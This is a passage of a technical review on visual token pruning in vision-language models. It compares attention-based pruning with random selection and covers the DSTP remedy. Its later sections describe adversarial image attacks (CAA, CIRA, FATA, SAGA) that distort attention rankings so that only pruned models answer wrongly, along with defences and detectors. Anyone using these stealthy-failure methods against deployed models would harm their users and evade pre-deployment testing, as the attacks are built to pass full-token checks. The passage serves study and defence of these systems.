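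Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why and When Visual Token Pruning Fails?*, measured how much attention over the visual tokens changes during generation. They used cosine similarity to compare the attention from each token of the answer with the attention from the last token of the prompt. For example, if attention over three patches goes from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the similarity is 0.92. If it goes to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) instead, the similarity is 0.33. They counted a shift whenever the similarity reached a low point below 0.7.

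Most ScienceQA answers had few shifts or none, while answers on MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematical problems with diagrams, typically had two or more. Answer length doesn't explain the difference, because MathVerse answers of up to 512 tokens had more shifts than ScienceQA answers of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. Shifts were concentrated in the first fifth of the answer for the simpler questions, but continued past the 60% mark for the mathematical ones.

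Kim and colleagues then measured the share of problems solved by the full model that it still solved after pruning with FastV. On both benchmarks, this share fell sharply as the number of shifts rose. This is only a correlation, since problems with more shifts may also be harder in other ways. The shifts are also changes in attention, and nobody removed patches at different moments to test whether their influence changed too.

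Attention sinks could distort the count. Suppose a sink keeps a weight of 0.5 while the only other attention, a weight of 0.1, moves from one patch to another. The similarity is still 0.96, even though the useful part of the attention has changed completely. In some of Kim and colleagues' ScienceQA examples, the question can be answered from the text alone, and attention stays on the background or the corners of the image. Some of the stability on ScienceQA may therefore come from questions for which the model hardly needs the image.

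Their remedy, DSTP, can be added to any method that prunes before the first word:

1. The original method selects its tokens as usual, but DSTP stores the others instead of discarding them.
2. At each step of the answer, DSTP compares the current attention over the retained tokens with their attention at the start.
3. If the similarity falls below 0.75, it ranks all the visual tokens, including the stored ones, by their current attention. It adds the highest-ranked ones to the original selection.
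4. After 20 steps, it goes back to the original selection.

Step 2 uses only the model's attention over the retained tokens, so if the model needs a stored patch but that attention doesn't change, the search doesn't start.

The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B with a third of its visual tokens. The averages are percentages of full-token performance on five reasoning benchmarks and on three simpler ones.

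| Method | Reasoning | Reasoning, with DSTP | Simpler questions | Simpler questions, with DSTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 55.7% | 82.9% | 94.3% | 97.5% |
| DivPrune | 55.2% | 83.8% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| VisionZip | 60.4% | 81.0% | 96.5% | 97.4% |

DivPrune selects tokens without using attention, and its performance on reasoning fell as much as FastV's. The problem is therefore not specific to attention scores. Any fixed selection of tokens can leave out information that a later step needs.

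On MathVerse, the full model scored 61.3, FastV 32.2 and FastV with DSTP 52.5. Kim and colleagues varied parts of the method to find the source of the gain. Adding tokens equally often but at random moments gave only 37.7, so the timing matters. Replacing the original tokens during each 20-step window, instead of adding to them, gave 45.1, so more than half of the gain doesn't depend on having extra tokens. Restoring every visual token during the windows gave 53.0, only 0.5 points more than DSTP.

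During the windows, the model had on average 38.1% of its visual tokens instead of 33.3%, so only about one in seven of the newly selected patches can have been missing from the original selection. Adding a few patches at the right step seems to make a large difference. However, none of these comparisons adds randomly chosen patches at the detected moments, so they don't establish how much the gain depends on using attention to choose them.

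The original selection also remains useful. When Kim and colleagues selected a new set after each window instead of reusing the first set, the MathVerse score fell from 52.5 to 44.0. They think attention in the middle of a solution falls on details for the current step and misses the picture as a whole. If so, re-ranking the tokens for every word, as the original version of FastV does, could also cause problems.

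Poor selection can cancel most of the time that pruning saves. On MathVerse, Qwen3-VL-4B's answers averaged 2,419 tokens with the full image and 2,932 with FastV. FastV generated each token faster, but because its answers were longer, it still took 119 seconds per problem, compared with 127 with the full image. With DSTP, answers averaged 2,413 tokens and took 103 seconds.

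## What the accuracy of pruned models shows

The main argument for attention scores is that models keep most of their accuracy when the visual tokens with the lowest scores are removed. In *GridPrune*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran FastV on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that it preserved 92.4% of full-token performance with a third of the visual tokens and 87.6% with a ninth. On this argument, deleting eight ninths of the tokens would have lowered accuracy much more if attention ranked them badly.

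That only follows if a bad ranking would ruin the answers, and on many benchmarks it wouldn't. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with the full image. After pruning, it gets 10 of those wrong and 10 others right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but a fifth of its answers have changed.

### Redundant images and easy questions

A benchmark can't be used to tell a good ranking of patches from a random selection if each question can be answered from any one of many patches. Suppose an object covers 20 of an image's 576 patches, and any one of them is enough to recognise it. A random quarter of the patches includes at least one of the 20 about 99.7% of the time, and a random ninth does about 91% of the time. But if the answer requires three particular patches, such as the digits of a house number, a random quarter contains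 all three less than 2% of the time.

General benchmarks seem to contain many such questions. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (2025) compared sophisticated ways of reducing tokens with simply shrinking the image before the model processes it. It found that shrinking the image consistently did better on general benchmarks with Qwen2-VL-7B, because low-resolution, global information was enough for a large share of the questions. On questions about charts, the sophisticated methods did better.

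On some benchmarks, accuracy barely depends on which visual tokens remain after pruning. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* includes a reversed version of FastV that keeps the tokens with the lowest attention scores. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 50.0 with the full image, 50.8 with the 64 highest-scoring tokens and 48.4 with the 64 lowest-scoring ones. A good VizWiz result after pruning is therefore almost no evidence that attention scores show which tokens the model relies on.

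### Random selection as a baseline

In *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?*, Peng, Du and colleagues (2025) compared ten existing methods without proposing their own, and called random pruning a "surprisingly strong baseline". The table shows InternVL3-8B's average scores across nine benchmarks. The average is 72.2 when no tokens are pruned.

| Selection | 33% kept | 22% kept | 11% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
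| Random, before the decoder | 64.7 | 62.9 | 60.7 |
| Random, inside the decoder | 67.1 | 63.9 | 60.7 |
| FastV | 66.2 | 65.0 | 62.3 |
| DivPrune | 69.5 | 67.6 | 64.0 |

When a third of the tokens are kept, FastV outperforms random selection applied before the decoder but not random selection applied inside it. The second comparison is fairer because FastV also prunes inside the decoder. FastV outperforms both random baselines at the two lower retention rates, but by less than three points.

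On LLaVA-1.5-7B, FastV averaged four to five points below random selection at all three rates. But on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, FastV scored 27.0 with a third of the tokens, while random selection scored 24.8. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a similar result for TextVQA, where FastV scored 53.6 with a quarter of the tokens and random selection scored 51.7. Text often occupies a few patches that a random selection is likely to miss, so one would expect a useful ranking to help here. With a ninth of the tokens, however, FastV scored slightly below random selection on both benchmarks.

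### Why random selection catches up in deep layers

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, examined how the advantage over random selection changes with depth. They define the information in visual token $k$ at layer $i$ as

$$I_i(k) = p_i(\{k\}) - p_i(\varnothing),$$

where $p_i(S)$ is the probability of the first word of the correct answer when only the visual tokens in $S$ continue past layer $i$. Suppose that after layer 3 the text alone gives the correct word a probability of 0.30, and the text with one patch gives it 0.45. The patch has an information value of 0.15. By layer 20 the probability might be 0.60 with or without the patch, because the text tokens have already absorbed what they need from the image. The patch's information is then zero.

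In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the information differed widely between patches in the first seven layers. The differences began to shrink around layer 9, and by layer 16 nearly all patches carried almost no information on MME. Wu and colleagues call the layer after which the model no longer needs any visual tokens the "information horizon". They then tested several pruning methods at successive layers. In layers 1 to 7, most methods kept more information than random selection, but from layer 14 random selection kept more than any of them.

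Accuracy followed a similar pattern. Wu and colleagues removed 87.5% of the visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. Existing methods for choosing which tokens to remove stopped beating random selection at layer 21 on MME and layer 24 on TextVQA. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 90% removed, no method beat random selection in layers 16 to 20 on any of three benchmarks.

This is weaker evidence against attention than the paper's title suggests. DivPrune and DART, which don't use attention, also lost their advantage. When no patch has much left to contribute, even a perfect ranking can't improve on a random one. Attention from the text could still be most informative in the middle layers, since a ranking can be accurate at a depth where it has little use. For the same reason, high accuracy after pruning deep in the decoder is almost no evidence for or against the scores.

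The horizon is later for tasks that need detail. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing all visual tokens at about layer 20 or later did not reduce accuracy on ScienceQA, MME and POPE, but removing them before about layer 27 reduced accuracy on TextVQA and OCRBench. In InternVL3.5-8B, the horizon was at about layer 20 for the first group of benchmarks and about layer 34 for the second.

The information measure is a limited guide to what a model relies on because it ranks visual tokens by how much they favour the correct answer. When Wu and colleagues removed the 75% of tokens with the least information at layer 10, LLaVA-1.5-7B's MME score rose 27.8% above its full-token level. They suggest that the removed tokens had been distracting the model, but the score could have risen even if those tokens were harmless, because the selection used the correct answer.

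Wu and colleagues recommend pruning with an existing method in the early layers and selecting tokens at random in the deep ones. At an average of 64 visual tokens per layer, this raised FastV's performance on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 60.9% to 77.8% of the full-token level. Removing every visual token in the deep layers also gave 77.8%, so random selection doesn't explain the gain. Pruning again later lets FastV keep 6% of the tokens after layer 2, whereas FastV alone must cut to 2% after layer 3 to reach the same average. Keeping some tokens to the end does help on text-heavy tasks. With half the tokens kept on average in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DivPrune scored 82.8 on TextVQA with random selection in the last layers and 75.8 with complete removal.

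These figures also show that a token count can be misleading. For FastV, "64 tokens" can mean the number left after pruning or the average over all layers, in which case most layers keep about 12. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, which counts the tokens left after pruning, reports that FastV preserved 78.2% of performance on a similar set of benchmarks.

### High-scoring against low-scoring tokens

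Comparing tokens from different parts of the ranking is a fairer test of whether the scores contain any information. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *SlimVLM* while studying a different kind of pruning, which shrinks the model itself by removing attention heads and feed-forward channels. They choose which parts to remove by measuring how much each contributes when the model runs on a few dozen MMBench questions. They repeated this measurement with different fifths of the visual tokens, ranked by average attention from the text, and removed 20% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model each time.

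The smaller model kept 92.4% of the original performance when Wen, Guo and colleagues used the highest-scoring fifth of visual tokens, 89.3% with the middle fifth and 84.8% with the lowest. They conclude that attention scores are effective indicators of how useful a visual token is. In a related comparison with equal numbers of visual and text tokens, the highest-scoring visual tokens gave 91.6% and random ones 89.5%.

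The steady decline from the highest-scoring tokens to the lowest is evidence that the ranking isn't arbitrary. However, these tokens only helped choose which parts of the model to remove. The smaller models had every visual token when they answered benchmark questions. Choosing the parts using all the visual tokens gave 73.3%, worse than using only the lowest-scoring fifth. Evidently, how well tokens work for this choice can depend on things other than how much an answer relies on them.

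The reversed FastV is a more direct test, since it prunes visual tokens while the model is answering. On eight benchmarks with LLaVA-1.5-7B, *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports these percentages of full-token performance:

| Tokens kept | 144 of 576 | 64 of 576 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention scores | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| Lowest attention scores | 70.8% | 61.8% |
| Random | 95.0% | 89.1% |

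Keeping the high-scoring tokens works much better than keeping the low-scoring ones, but keeping random tokens works better than either. The ranking can contain information about individual patches and still produce a poor set, because it is biased by position and the selected patches can be near-duplicates. Position may also explain part of the difference in usefulness between high- and low-scoring tokens, since the lowest-scoring patches probably come mostly from the upper rows of the image.

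### Text, charts and localisation

Errors in the ranking hurt accuracy when a question depends on small details. *D²Pruner* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares FastV with two methods that don't use attention, DART and DivPrune. The table gives performance as a percentage of the full-token level, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the first five rows and InternVL-2.5-8B in the last two.

| Task | FastV, 25% kept | DART, 25% | DivPrune, 25% | FastV, 10% kept | DART, 10% | DivPrune, 10% |
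|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (MME, MMStar, POPE) | 90 | 91 | 93 | 71 | 79 | 84 |
| Science diagrams (AI2D) | 91 | 84 | 94 | 78 | 79 | 85 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 98 | 85 | 92 | 87 | 63 | 77 |
| Documents (DocVQA) | 78 | 58 | 81 | 40 | 33 | 54 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 82 | 64 | 76 | 50 | 43 | 51 |
| General questions and captions (seven benchmarks) | 98 | 97 | 96 | 88 | 85 | 91 |
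| Locating a described object (RefCOCO, RefCOCO+, RefCOCOg) | 86 | 74 | 81 | 35 | 22 | 41 |

All three methods do badly on documents, charts and localisation when only a tenth of the tokens remain, so attention can't be the only cause of the poor results. In localisation, a model has to draw a box around an object, and a missing patch at the edge can put the box in the wrong place. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested localisation in LLaVA-1.5-7B with 22% of the tokens. Random selection was the best of the methods it tried, but it preserved only 23% of full performance. FastV preserved 19% and SparseVLM 5%.

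FastV is clearly strong at reading text in photographs. Zheng and colleagues also found this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With about a tenth of the visual tokens, FastV scored 73.8 on TextVQA and DivPrune scored 67.0, although DivPrune did better on general benchmarks such as MMBench. FastV probably does better on TextVQA because it uses the question to choose tokens, which DivPrune doesn't. CDPruner, which compares the visual tokens with the question directly, scored 77.8 on TextVQA, so attention may not be the best way to use the question.

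On charts, the size of FastV's loss depends heavily on the model and setup. Zheng and colleagues found that with about a tenth of the tokens, FastV kept 61% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ChartQA score, compared with 50% in the table. Kang and colleagues found that FastV lowered the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 83.5 to 43.6 with 30% of the tokens and to 19.4 with 10%. ZOO-Prune, which doesn't use attention, scored 70.8 with 30% and 41.0 with 10%. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, FastV lost less than six points even with 10% of the tokens, so testing only on MMMU would not reveal the losses on charts.

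The comparisons by Duan, Zhang, Zheng, Kang and their colleagues all come from papers that propose a competing method, and their FastV results can differ widely. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B with 320 tokens, FastV scores 49.5 on POPE in Zheng and colleagues' paper, 71.7 in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' and 78.3 in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, although the full-token scores are almost identical. This spread is larger than most of the differences between methods, so small gaps in such tables mean little. DART's weak results in the table are unlikely to reflect bias against it, because *D²Pruner* and DART share two authors.

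Results from Zhang, Yu and colleagues' own method suggest that attention does contain information about where objects are. The method uses the average attention on 1,000 photographs to correct the scores for position bias, then spreads out the tokens it selects. With a tenth of the tokens, it preserved 86% of InternVL-2.5-8B's localisation performance, compared with 35% for FastV. Those photographs and the ones in the localisation benchmarks all come from COCO, so the gain could be smaller on other kinds of image.

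### Choosing a retention rate and checking the scores

Pruning up to half the visual tokens by attention is fairly safe for general questions about single images, but pruning at random may work nearly as well. When keeping about a quarter of the tokens, attention is a reasonable way to choose them for reading signs and labels in photographs. Pruning this heavily needs more caution for charts and documents, where FastV lost about a fifth of its performance in the table and far more in Qwen3-VL-8B. When keeping only a tenth of the tokens, uncorrected attention scores are too unreliable for charts, documents or localisation.

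Extreme pruning may save too little extra time to justify the drop in performance. When Kang and colleagues timed Qwen3-VL-8B, using FastV to keep 20% of the tokens cut the time to the first word of the answer from 364 to 256 milliseconds. Keeping 10% saved only another 9 milliseconds, but average performance on their eight benchmarks fell from 76% to 66% of its level with all the tokens.

Published averages can't settle whether the scores work for a particular model and task, but a few checks can:

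1. **Compare with random selection.** The random version should remove the same number of tokens at the same layer, and several random draws are better than one. A shrunken image with a similar number of tokens is another useful baseline. If attention doesn't beat both, it isn't earning its extra complexity.
2. **Test fine details separately.** Charts, documents, small text and localisation each need their own result, as do questions about several images if the model will receive them. An overall average can hide a collapse in one of these.
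3. **Measure influence on a sample.** Zheng and colleagues' design of 200 questions with 32 tokens each takes 6,400 extra runs, which is affordable as a one-off test. The test should delete the tokens instead of blanking them, and use the model's final answer as the target.
4. **Delete whole sets as well.** Removing one token at a time misses duplicates. One can delete all the tokens that the scores would discard, then delete random sets of the same size, and count how often each changes the full model's answer. The scores are useful if their deletions change fewer answers.

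The fourth check is the closest to what pruning does. It doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an engineer can run it on the images and questions that users send. Scores that pass it on ordinary images may still be unreliable on images altered to distort them.

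## Attacks that use or manipulate the scores

An attacker can make a vision-language model answer a question about an image wrongly by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers usually limit how much each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255, may change. A limit of 32/255 allows a change of up to 32, or about an eighth of the range.

Some attacks change the attention scores so that pruning discards the patches the model needs. Others don't involve pruning and use the scores only to choose where to alter the image.

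### Random noise reorders the patches

Zhang and colleagues first tested random noise in their study of the security of pruned models. Noise limited to 32/255 lowered LLaVA's accuracy on POPE from 97.8% to 95.5% when the model kept every token, and from 88.4% to 79.1% when FastV kept a fifth of them. The extra loss grew as the model kept fewer tokens.

Noise can harm a pruned model by damaging the tokens it keeps or by changing which tokens it keeps. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues ran the model on noisy images but made it keep the patches that ranked highest in the clean versions. Accuracy returned almost to its level on clean images, so most of the lost accuracy came from the change in which patches the model kept. As the noise increased, the patch ranking correlated less with the clean ranking, and more of the 100 lowest-scoring patches moved into the top 100.

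Scores from the vision encoder are also unstable. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared each image with three copies shifted by seven pixels, or half a patch. Of the 32 patches that received the most attention from the class token, only 20% stayed in the top 32 in all four versions. For the top 192, the figure was 44%. Some of this instability is unavoidable, because the patches of a shifted copy don't cover exactly the same pixels as the original ones.

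### An attack that spares the full-token model

Zhang and colleagues then designed a compression-aware attack (CAA) to make a model fail only when it prunes visual tokens. An engineer who tested the altered image with all its tokens kept would see a correct answer. The failure would appear once the system started pruning, for example to save time under heavy load.

The main version assumes the attacker knows the model's parameters, the question, the pruning layer and the retention rate. It alters only the lowest-scoring patches, so that they outrank the relevant ones. The table shows accuracy when FastV keeps 20% of the visual tokens after layer 2 and changes are limited to 32/255.

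| Model and benchmark | Clean, all tokens | Clean, pruned | Attacked, all tokens | Attacked, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, POPE | 97.8% | 88.4% | 92.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, POPE | 95.5% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 6.1% |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 88.2% | 74.3% | 73.5% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 91.4% | 66.6% | 85.9% | 19.2% |

Across three models, three benchmarks and three pruning methods (FastV, PyramidDrop and SparseVLM), full-token models under the attack kept 92% of their normal accuracy on average, while pruned models lost 57% of theirs. Ordinary attacks, which target the full-token model, broke both versions and often harmed the pruned one slightly less.

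The 6% accuracy on POPE is well below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions because Zhang and colleagues tested only questions that the model answers differently without the image. Since there are only two possible answers, a model that is right with the image must be wrong without it. A pruned model that has lost the relevant patches and gives the answer it would give without an image therefore scores close to zero. The same attack would cause fewer wrong answers on an ordinary mix of questions.

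Zhang and colleagues also tracked the rankings from layer to layer. The altered patches rose into the top 100 at layer 2. When no tokens were pruned, later layers shifted attention back to the patches that had ranked highest in the clean image, many of which were missing from the pruned model.

The attacker doesn't need to know the exact pruning settings. Images designed to disturb the ranking at layer 8 still caused many failures in a model that pruned after layer 2, though fewer than images designed for layer 2. Zhang and colleagues also built a version for attackers with no access to the target model. They computed the changes on one model and tested the images on another, which kept 81% to 89% of its full-token accuracy. When the target kept 20% of its tokens after layer 2, pruned accuracy fell by 53% to 58%. This version adds a border that takes up about 30% of the patches and can have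 any colours. Zhang and colleagues argue that the border resembles a natural margin, but it visibly changes the image.

### Swapping tokens back

If these failures come from keeping the wrong tokens, swapping a few tokens should correct some of the failures. Li and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5 and VisionZip. They altered images with VEAttack, an existing attack on vision encoders, and collected cases where the model answered correctly with all its tokens but incorrectly after pruning. They then swapped some of the retained tokens for the same number of discarded ones, without changing the image further.

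The table shows the share of wrong answers that became right when 7.5% of the tokens kept individually were swapped. VisionZip also keeps a few merged tokens, which were recomputed after each swap.

| Tokens put back | Tokens taken out | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 17.4% |
| Helpful | Random | 33.4% |
| Random | Unhelpful | 28.0% |
| Helpful | Unhelpful | 42.0% |

At the smallest budget, 7.5% was two of 27 tokens. Swapping two well-chosen tokens corrected 38.6% of the failures, compared with 16.1% for two random ones.

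Li and colleagues identified helpful tokens by using gradients to estimate how strongly each one supported the correct answer. The experiment shows that a better set of tokens was available, but a real pruning method could not choose it this way because it would not have the correct answer. The test with noisy images is better evidence that ranking errors cause failures, because it used only the ranking from the clean images and not the answer.

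Most of the failures remained even after the best swaps, perhaps partly because the attack had damaged some of the restored tokens. Restoring helpful tokens raised the correction rate by 20.5 percentage points in the third of cases where the attack had changed those tokens least, and by 10.3 points in the third where it had changed them most. Li and colleagues treat this as an association because they didn't vary the damage directly.

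### Attacks with access to the vision encoder only

Li and colleagues' own attack, CIRA, requires much less knowledge than CAA. The attacker can access the vision encoder but not the language model, the question, the pruning method or the exact number of tokens kept. This is plausible because LLaVA-1.5 uses a publicly available encoder. CIRA moves encoder attention away from the highest-scoring patches but keeps their vectors similar to the originals, so the model can still use them when no tokens are pruned.

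Li and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly on the clean image both with and without pruning, and counted how often the attack made only the pruned model fail. With a limit of 4/255, this happened for 20.4% of questions on average, across three benchmarks and four pruning methods. The rate was 12% with 192 tokens and 29% with 32. The full-token model failed on 6.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

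CAGE, an earlier attack by another group, damages the features of tokens that are likely to survive pruning. In the same tests, it made the full-token model fail on 50% of questions, while pruning caused failures on only 5.9%. CAGE therefore mainly attacks the underlying model.

CIRA almost reversed the encoder's ranking. The highest-scoring eighth of the patches moved down by about half the length of the list, and the lowest-scoring eighth moved up by about three quarters. Accuracy with all tokens kept fell only slightly, from 84.6% to 82.6% on POPE and from 60.3% to 57.1% on TextVQA. With FastV, the attack also caused failures that occurred only when tokens were pruned, on about 16% of questions, so disturbing the encoder's ranking evidently somewhat affects the decoder's ranking too.

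*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar attack, FATA, which also requires access only to the vision encoder. With a perturbation limit of 2/255, LLaVA-1.5 kept 96.3% of its full-token accuracy. Under attack, the pruned model failed on 22.1% of the questions that it had answered correctly on the clean image and that the full-token model still answered correctly.

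Much of that 22.1% probably doesn't come from manipulating attention. When Yan and colleagues removed the part of the attack that lowers attention, leaving only the part that keeps important vectors close to their original directions, the rate was still 14.5%. With only the part that lowers attention, the rate was 32.9%, but the full-token model kept just 66.7% of its accuracy. The 14.5% rate may reflect how they chose the number of tokens to keep. For each benchmark and pruning method, they used the smallest number that preserved at least 80% of clean accuracy, and at that point many answers may change after almost any disturbance.

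Yan and colleagues also adapted FATA to newer models. When Qwen3.5-9B kept all its visual tokens, the attack lowered accuracy only from 89.6% to 88.9%. When pruning left a ninth of the tokens on open questions and an eighteenth on multiple-choice ones, accuracy was 65.1% on clean images and 48.5% on attacked ones. Pruning alone therefore lowered accuracy by 24.5 points, and the attack lowered it by another 16.6.

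### Why CAA looks weaker in the later tests

Both later papers compare their attacks with CAA, and it does far worse there than in the original experiments.

| | CAA's original test | CIRA's test | FATA's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on changes | 32/255 | 4/255 | 2/255 |
| Pruning | Inside the decoder | Three methods before the decoder, and FastV | Before the decoder |
| Measure | Fall in pruned accuracy, relative to clean images | Share of questions that only the pruned model gets wrong | Share of questions the full-token model still answers that the pruned model gets wrong |
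| CAA's result on LLaVA models | 57% (average includes Qwen2.5-VL) | 3.2% | 15.7% |

The pruning methods explain only part of the difference. CAA raises attention from the text in a decoder layer. VisionZip and the other methods that prune before the decoder don't use that attention, so CAA may do little to their scores. But FastV does use attention in the decoder, and CAA still caused pruning-only failures on just 3% of questions with FastV in CIRA's test on LLaVA-1.5.

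The measures also differ, but not by enough to explain the different results. In the original test on POPE with LLaVA and FastV, the full-token and pruned models must have agreed on the correct answer to at least 86% of the clean questions. After the attack, the full-token model was wrong on 8% of questions and the pruned model was right on 36%. Even if all of those questions were among the 86%, that leaves at least 42% of all questions on which only the pruned model failed. Li and colleagues' measure would put the failure rate at almost half.

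The smaller limit probably matters a great deal. CAA alters only part of the image, and a limit of 4/255 lets each colour value change only an eighth as much as 32/255 does. Zhang and colleagues also found that the attack was weaker at 16/255 than at 32/255. The choice of questions should matter too, because Li and colleagues used a random sample from POPE, so a model that lost the relevant patches could still guess some answers correctly.

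CAA can work with small changes, though. At 4/255, it caused more pruning-only failures with FastV than CIRA did on all three benchmarks, in both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, when averaged over the different numbers of tokens kept. On TextVQA in Qwen3-VL-8B, CAA averaged 42% and CIRA 36%. CAA's weak result on LLaVA-1.5 is therefore not good evidence that FastV is safe from it in newer models.

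FATA's test is harder to compare with the original. Yan and colleagues replace discarded tokens with copies of similar retained ones, so the language model still receives a full-length sequence. Their CAA images also scored 77.4% on TextVQA with all the tokens and an average of 81.5% with 192, although the attack is designed to make scores fall when tokens are discarded. CAA's rate of 15.7% is close to the 14.5% that FATA reached without lowering attention, so CAA may have had little effect on the rankings in this setting.

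### What an overturned ranking says about influence

An attacker can cause a pruning-only failure by raising the scores of irrelevant patches above those of the relevant ones, even if the irrelevant patches have little influence on the answer. The full-token model still answers correctly, which shows that the layer-2 ranking can be reversed without changing the answer. In these images, layer-2 attention is therefore a poor guide to what the model relies on.

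Each pruning-only failure also serves as an ablation. The image and question are the same in both runs, but the model answers correctly with all the tokens and incorrectly without the discarded ones. Those tokens must have mattered together, despite their low scores. Duplicate tokens don't distort this comparison, as they can in tests that blank one token at a time.

However, the attacker chose these images because they make the scores fail, so the images show how far attention and influence can diverge, but not how often this happens in ordinary photographs. The results with random noise are more relevant to ordinary use, and those losses were much smaller.

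Scores from deeper layers seem somewhat harder to manipulate. Zhang and colleagues designed the border version of CAA to disturb all layers from 1 to 11. With 20% of the tokens kept, it lowered the pruned model's accuracy by 53% to 58% when the model pruned after layer 2, and by 35% to 49% when it pruned after layer 8. However, pruning later saves less computation.

It is also unclear whether methods that don't use attention would be safer. None of the three papers tested DivPrune or another method based purely on diversity. An attacker could presumably try to change the distances between visual tokens instead of their attention scores.

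### Using attention to choose where to attack

Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, use attention to choose which parts of an image to alter. Their attack, SAGA, makes a model describe the image as something the attacker has chosen. It takes an attention map from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, and concentrates its changes on the regions with high attention. The attacker needs no access to the target model. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, SAGA succeeded on 35% of images with Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 25% for the best earlier attack, but on only 12% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

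Kwak and colleagues first tested whether regions with more attention are more sensitive to changes. They paired each of ten images with each of five target descriptions and selected 20 random regions for each of the 50 pairs. They made one small change within each region, recorded how much the attack's loss changed, and compared this with the region's average attention. The correlation was positive in most layers of two LLaVA models and Qwen3-VL-8B. It was strongest at layer 29 in Qwen3-VL-8B, but in some layers it was not statistically significant.

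This experiment is weaker support for attention scores than it may seem. The 1,000 measurements come from only ten images, so they are not independent. The loss measures how similar an image encoder's output is to the target description, not how much a patch influences a vision-language model's answer. Because the experiment averages attention over a region, it can't show whether the scores rank the patches inside that region correctly.

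Kwak and colleagues also ran the attack on high-attention, random and low-attention regions, with the same schedule of changes. The last row gives the best result from earlier attacks.

| Regions attacked | Success on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Success on Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| High attention | 49.0% | 47% |
| Random | 47.2% | 45% |
| Low attention | 46.2% | 43% |
| Best earlier attack | 36% | 42% |

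Targeting high-attention regions worked best on both models, but only by two to four points. If each figure comes from the full set of 1,000 images, its margin of error is about three points, although using the same images for every version makes the comparison more precise. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, even the version that targeted low-attention regions beat the earlier attacks by ten points, so most of SAGA's advantage on that model must come from something other than targeting high-attention regions.

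The order of the changes mattered more on some models. Attacks on the same regions succeeded on 49% of images in SAGA's order and 40% in reverse, averaged across four models. Kwak and colleagues base their order on how attention moves during an attack. When they attacked the 10% of patches with the most attention, the average attention on those patches roughly halved. If the attack affected only those patches, the softmax would raise attention on all the others by the same percentage, about 32% on these figures. Attention rose by 43% on the next-highest 10% and by 28% on the remaining patches, so the attack must have had some effect outside the region too.

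SAGA also works almost as well without updating its attention map as the image changes. Recomputing the map raised average success only from 47% to 48% and took four times as long. Because SAGA works with a map that another model computed from the original image, it needs only a rough indication of which regions matter. It could therefore succeed even if attention scores ranked individual patches badly.

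### Defences and their limits

Zhang and colleagues tried to detect CAA in two ways. They compared each image with rotated, blurred or compressed copies of it, but the similarities for clean and attacked images overlapped heavily. Detecting the attack from shifts in the model's predictions worked no better than chance, because the attack is designed to leave the model's behaviour unchanged when it uses all the visual tokens.

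They also tried removing suspicious regions before running the model. The table shows accuracy after pruning.

| Regions removed | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 33.7% |
| Ranked highest by LLaVA, the model under attack | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| Ranked lowest by LLaVA | 83.6% | 34.2% |
| Ranked lowest by Qwen2.5-VL | 80.6% | 39.8% |
| Random | 81.9% | 40.4% |

Removing the highest-ranked regions stops much of the attack but lowers performance on clean images by almost 19 points, because those regions usually contain the evidence. Removing the regions that a second model ranks as least important works no better than removing regions at random, since the two models often rank different regions as unimportant.

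A more promising defence makes the ranking more stable. Li and colleagues rank the patches in the original image and in the three shifted copies, then average the ranks. Patches that CIRA promotes usually rank highly in only one of the four versions. With VisionZip, averaging reduced pruning-only failures under CIRA from 18.2% to 3.4%. But when the attacker knew about the defence and designed the changes for all four versions, the rate rose to 12.7%, compared with 17.0% for the same attack without the defence.

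This defence requires the vision encoder to process four images instead of one. It adds no work for the language model if the pruning method removes tokens before the decoder. FastV prunes inside the decoder, so all four versions would also have to pass through the first decoder layers. Li and colleagues tested the defence only with VisionZip.

Yan and colleagues tested three detectors, each set to raise a false alarm on 5% of unattacked images. The best one monitors activations in the vision encoder, the connector and the language model. It caught 49.7% of FATA images and 53.3% of CAA images, helped by the fact that Yan and colleagues built it using examples from the version of FATA that only lowers attention. A second detector, which looks for unusual features, caught 13.4% of FATA images and 46.8% of CAA images. The third compares the model's answers before and after small changes to the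 image, and scores them against the correct answer, which a system in use wouldn't have. It caught less than 3% of the images from either attack.

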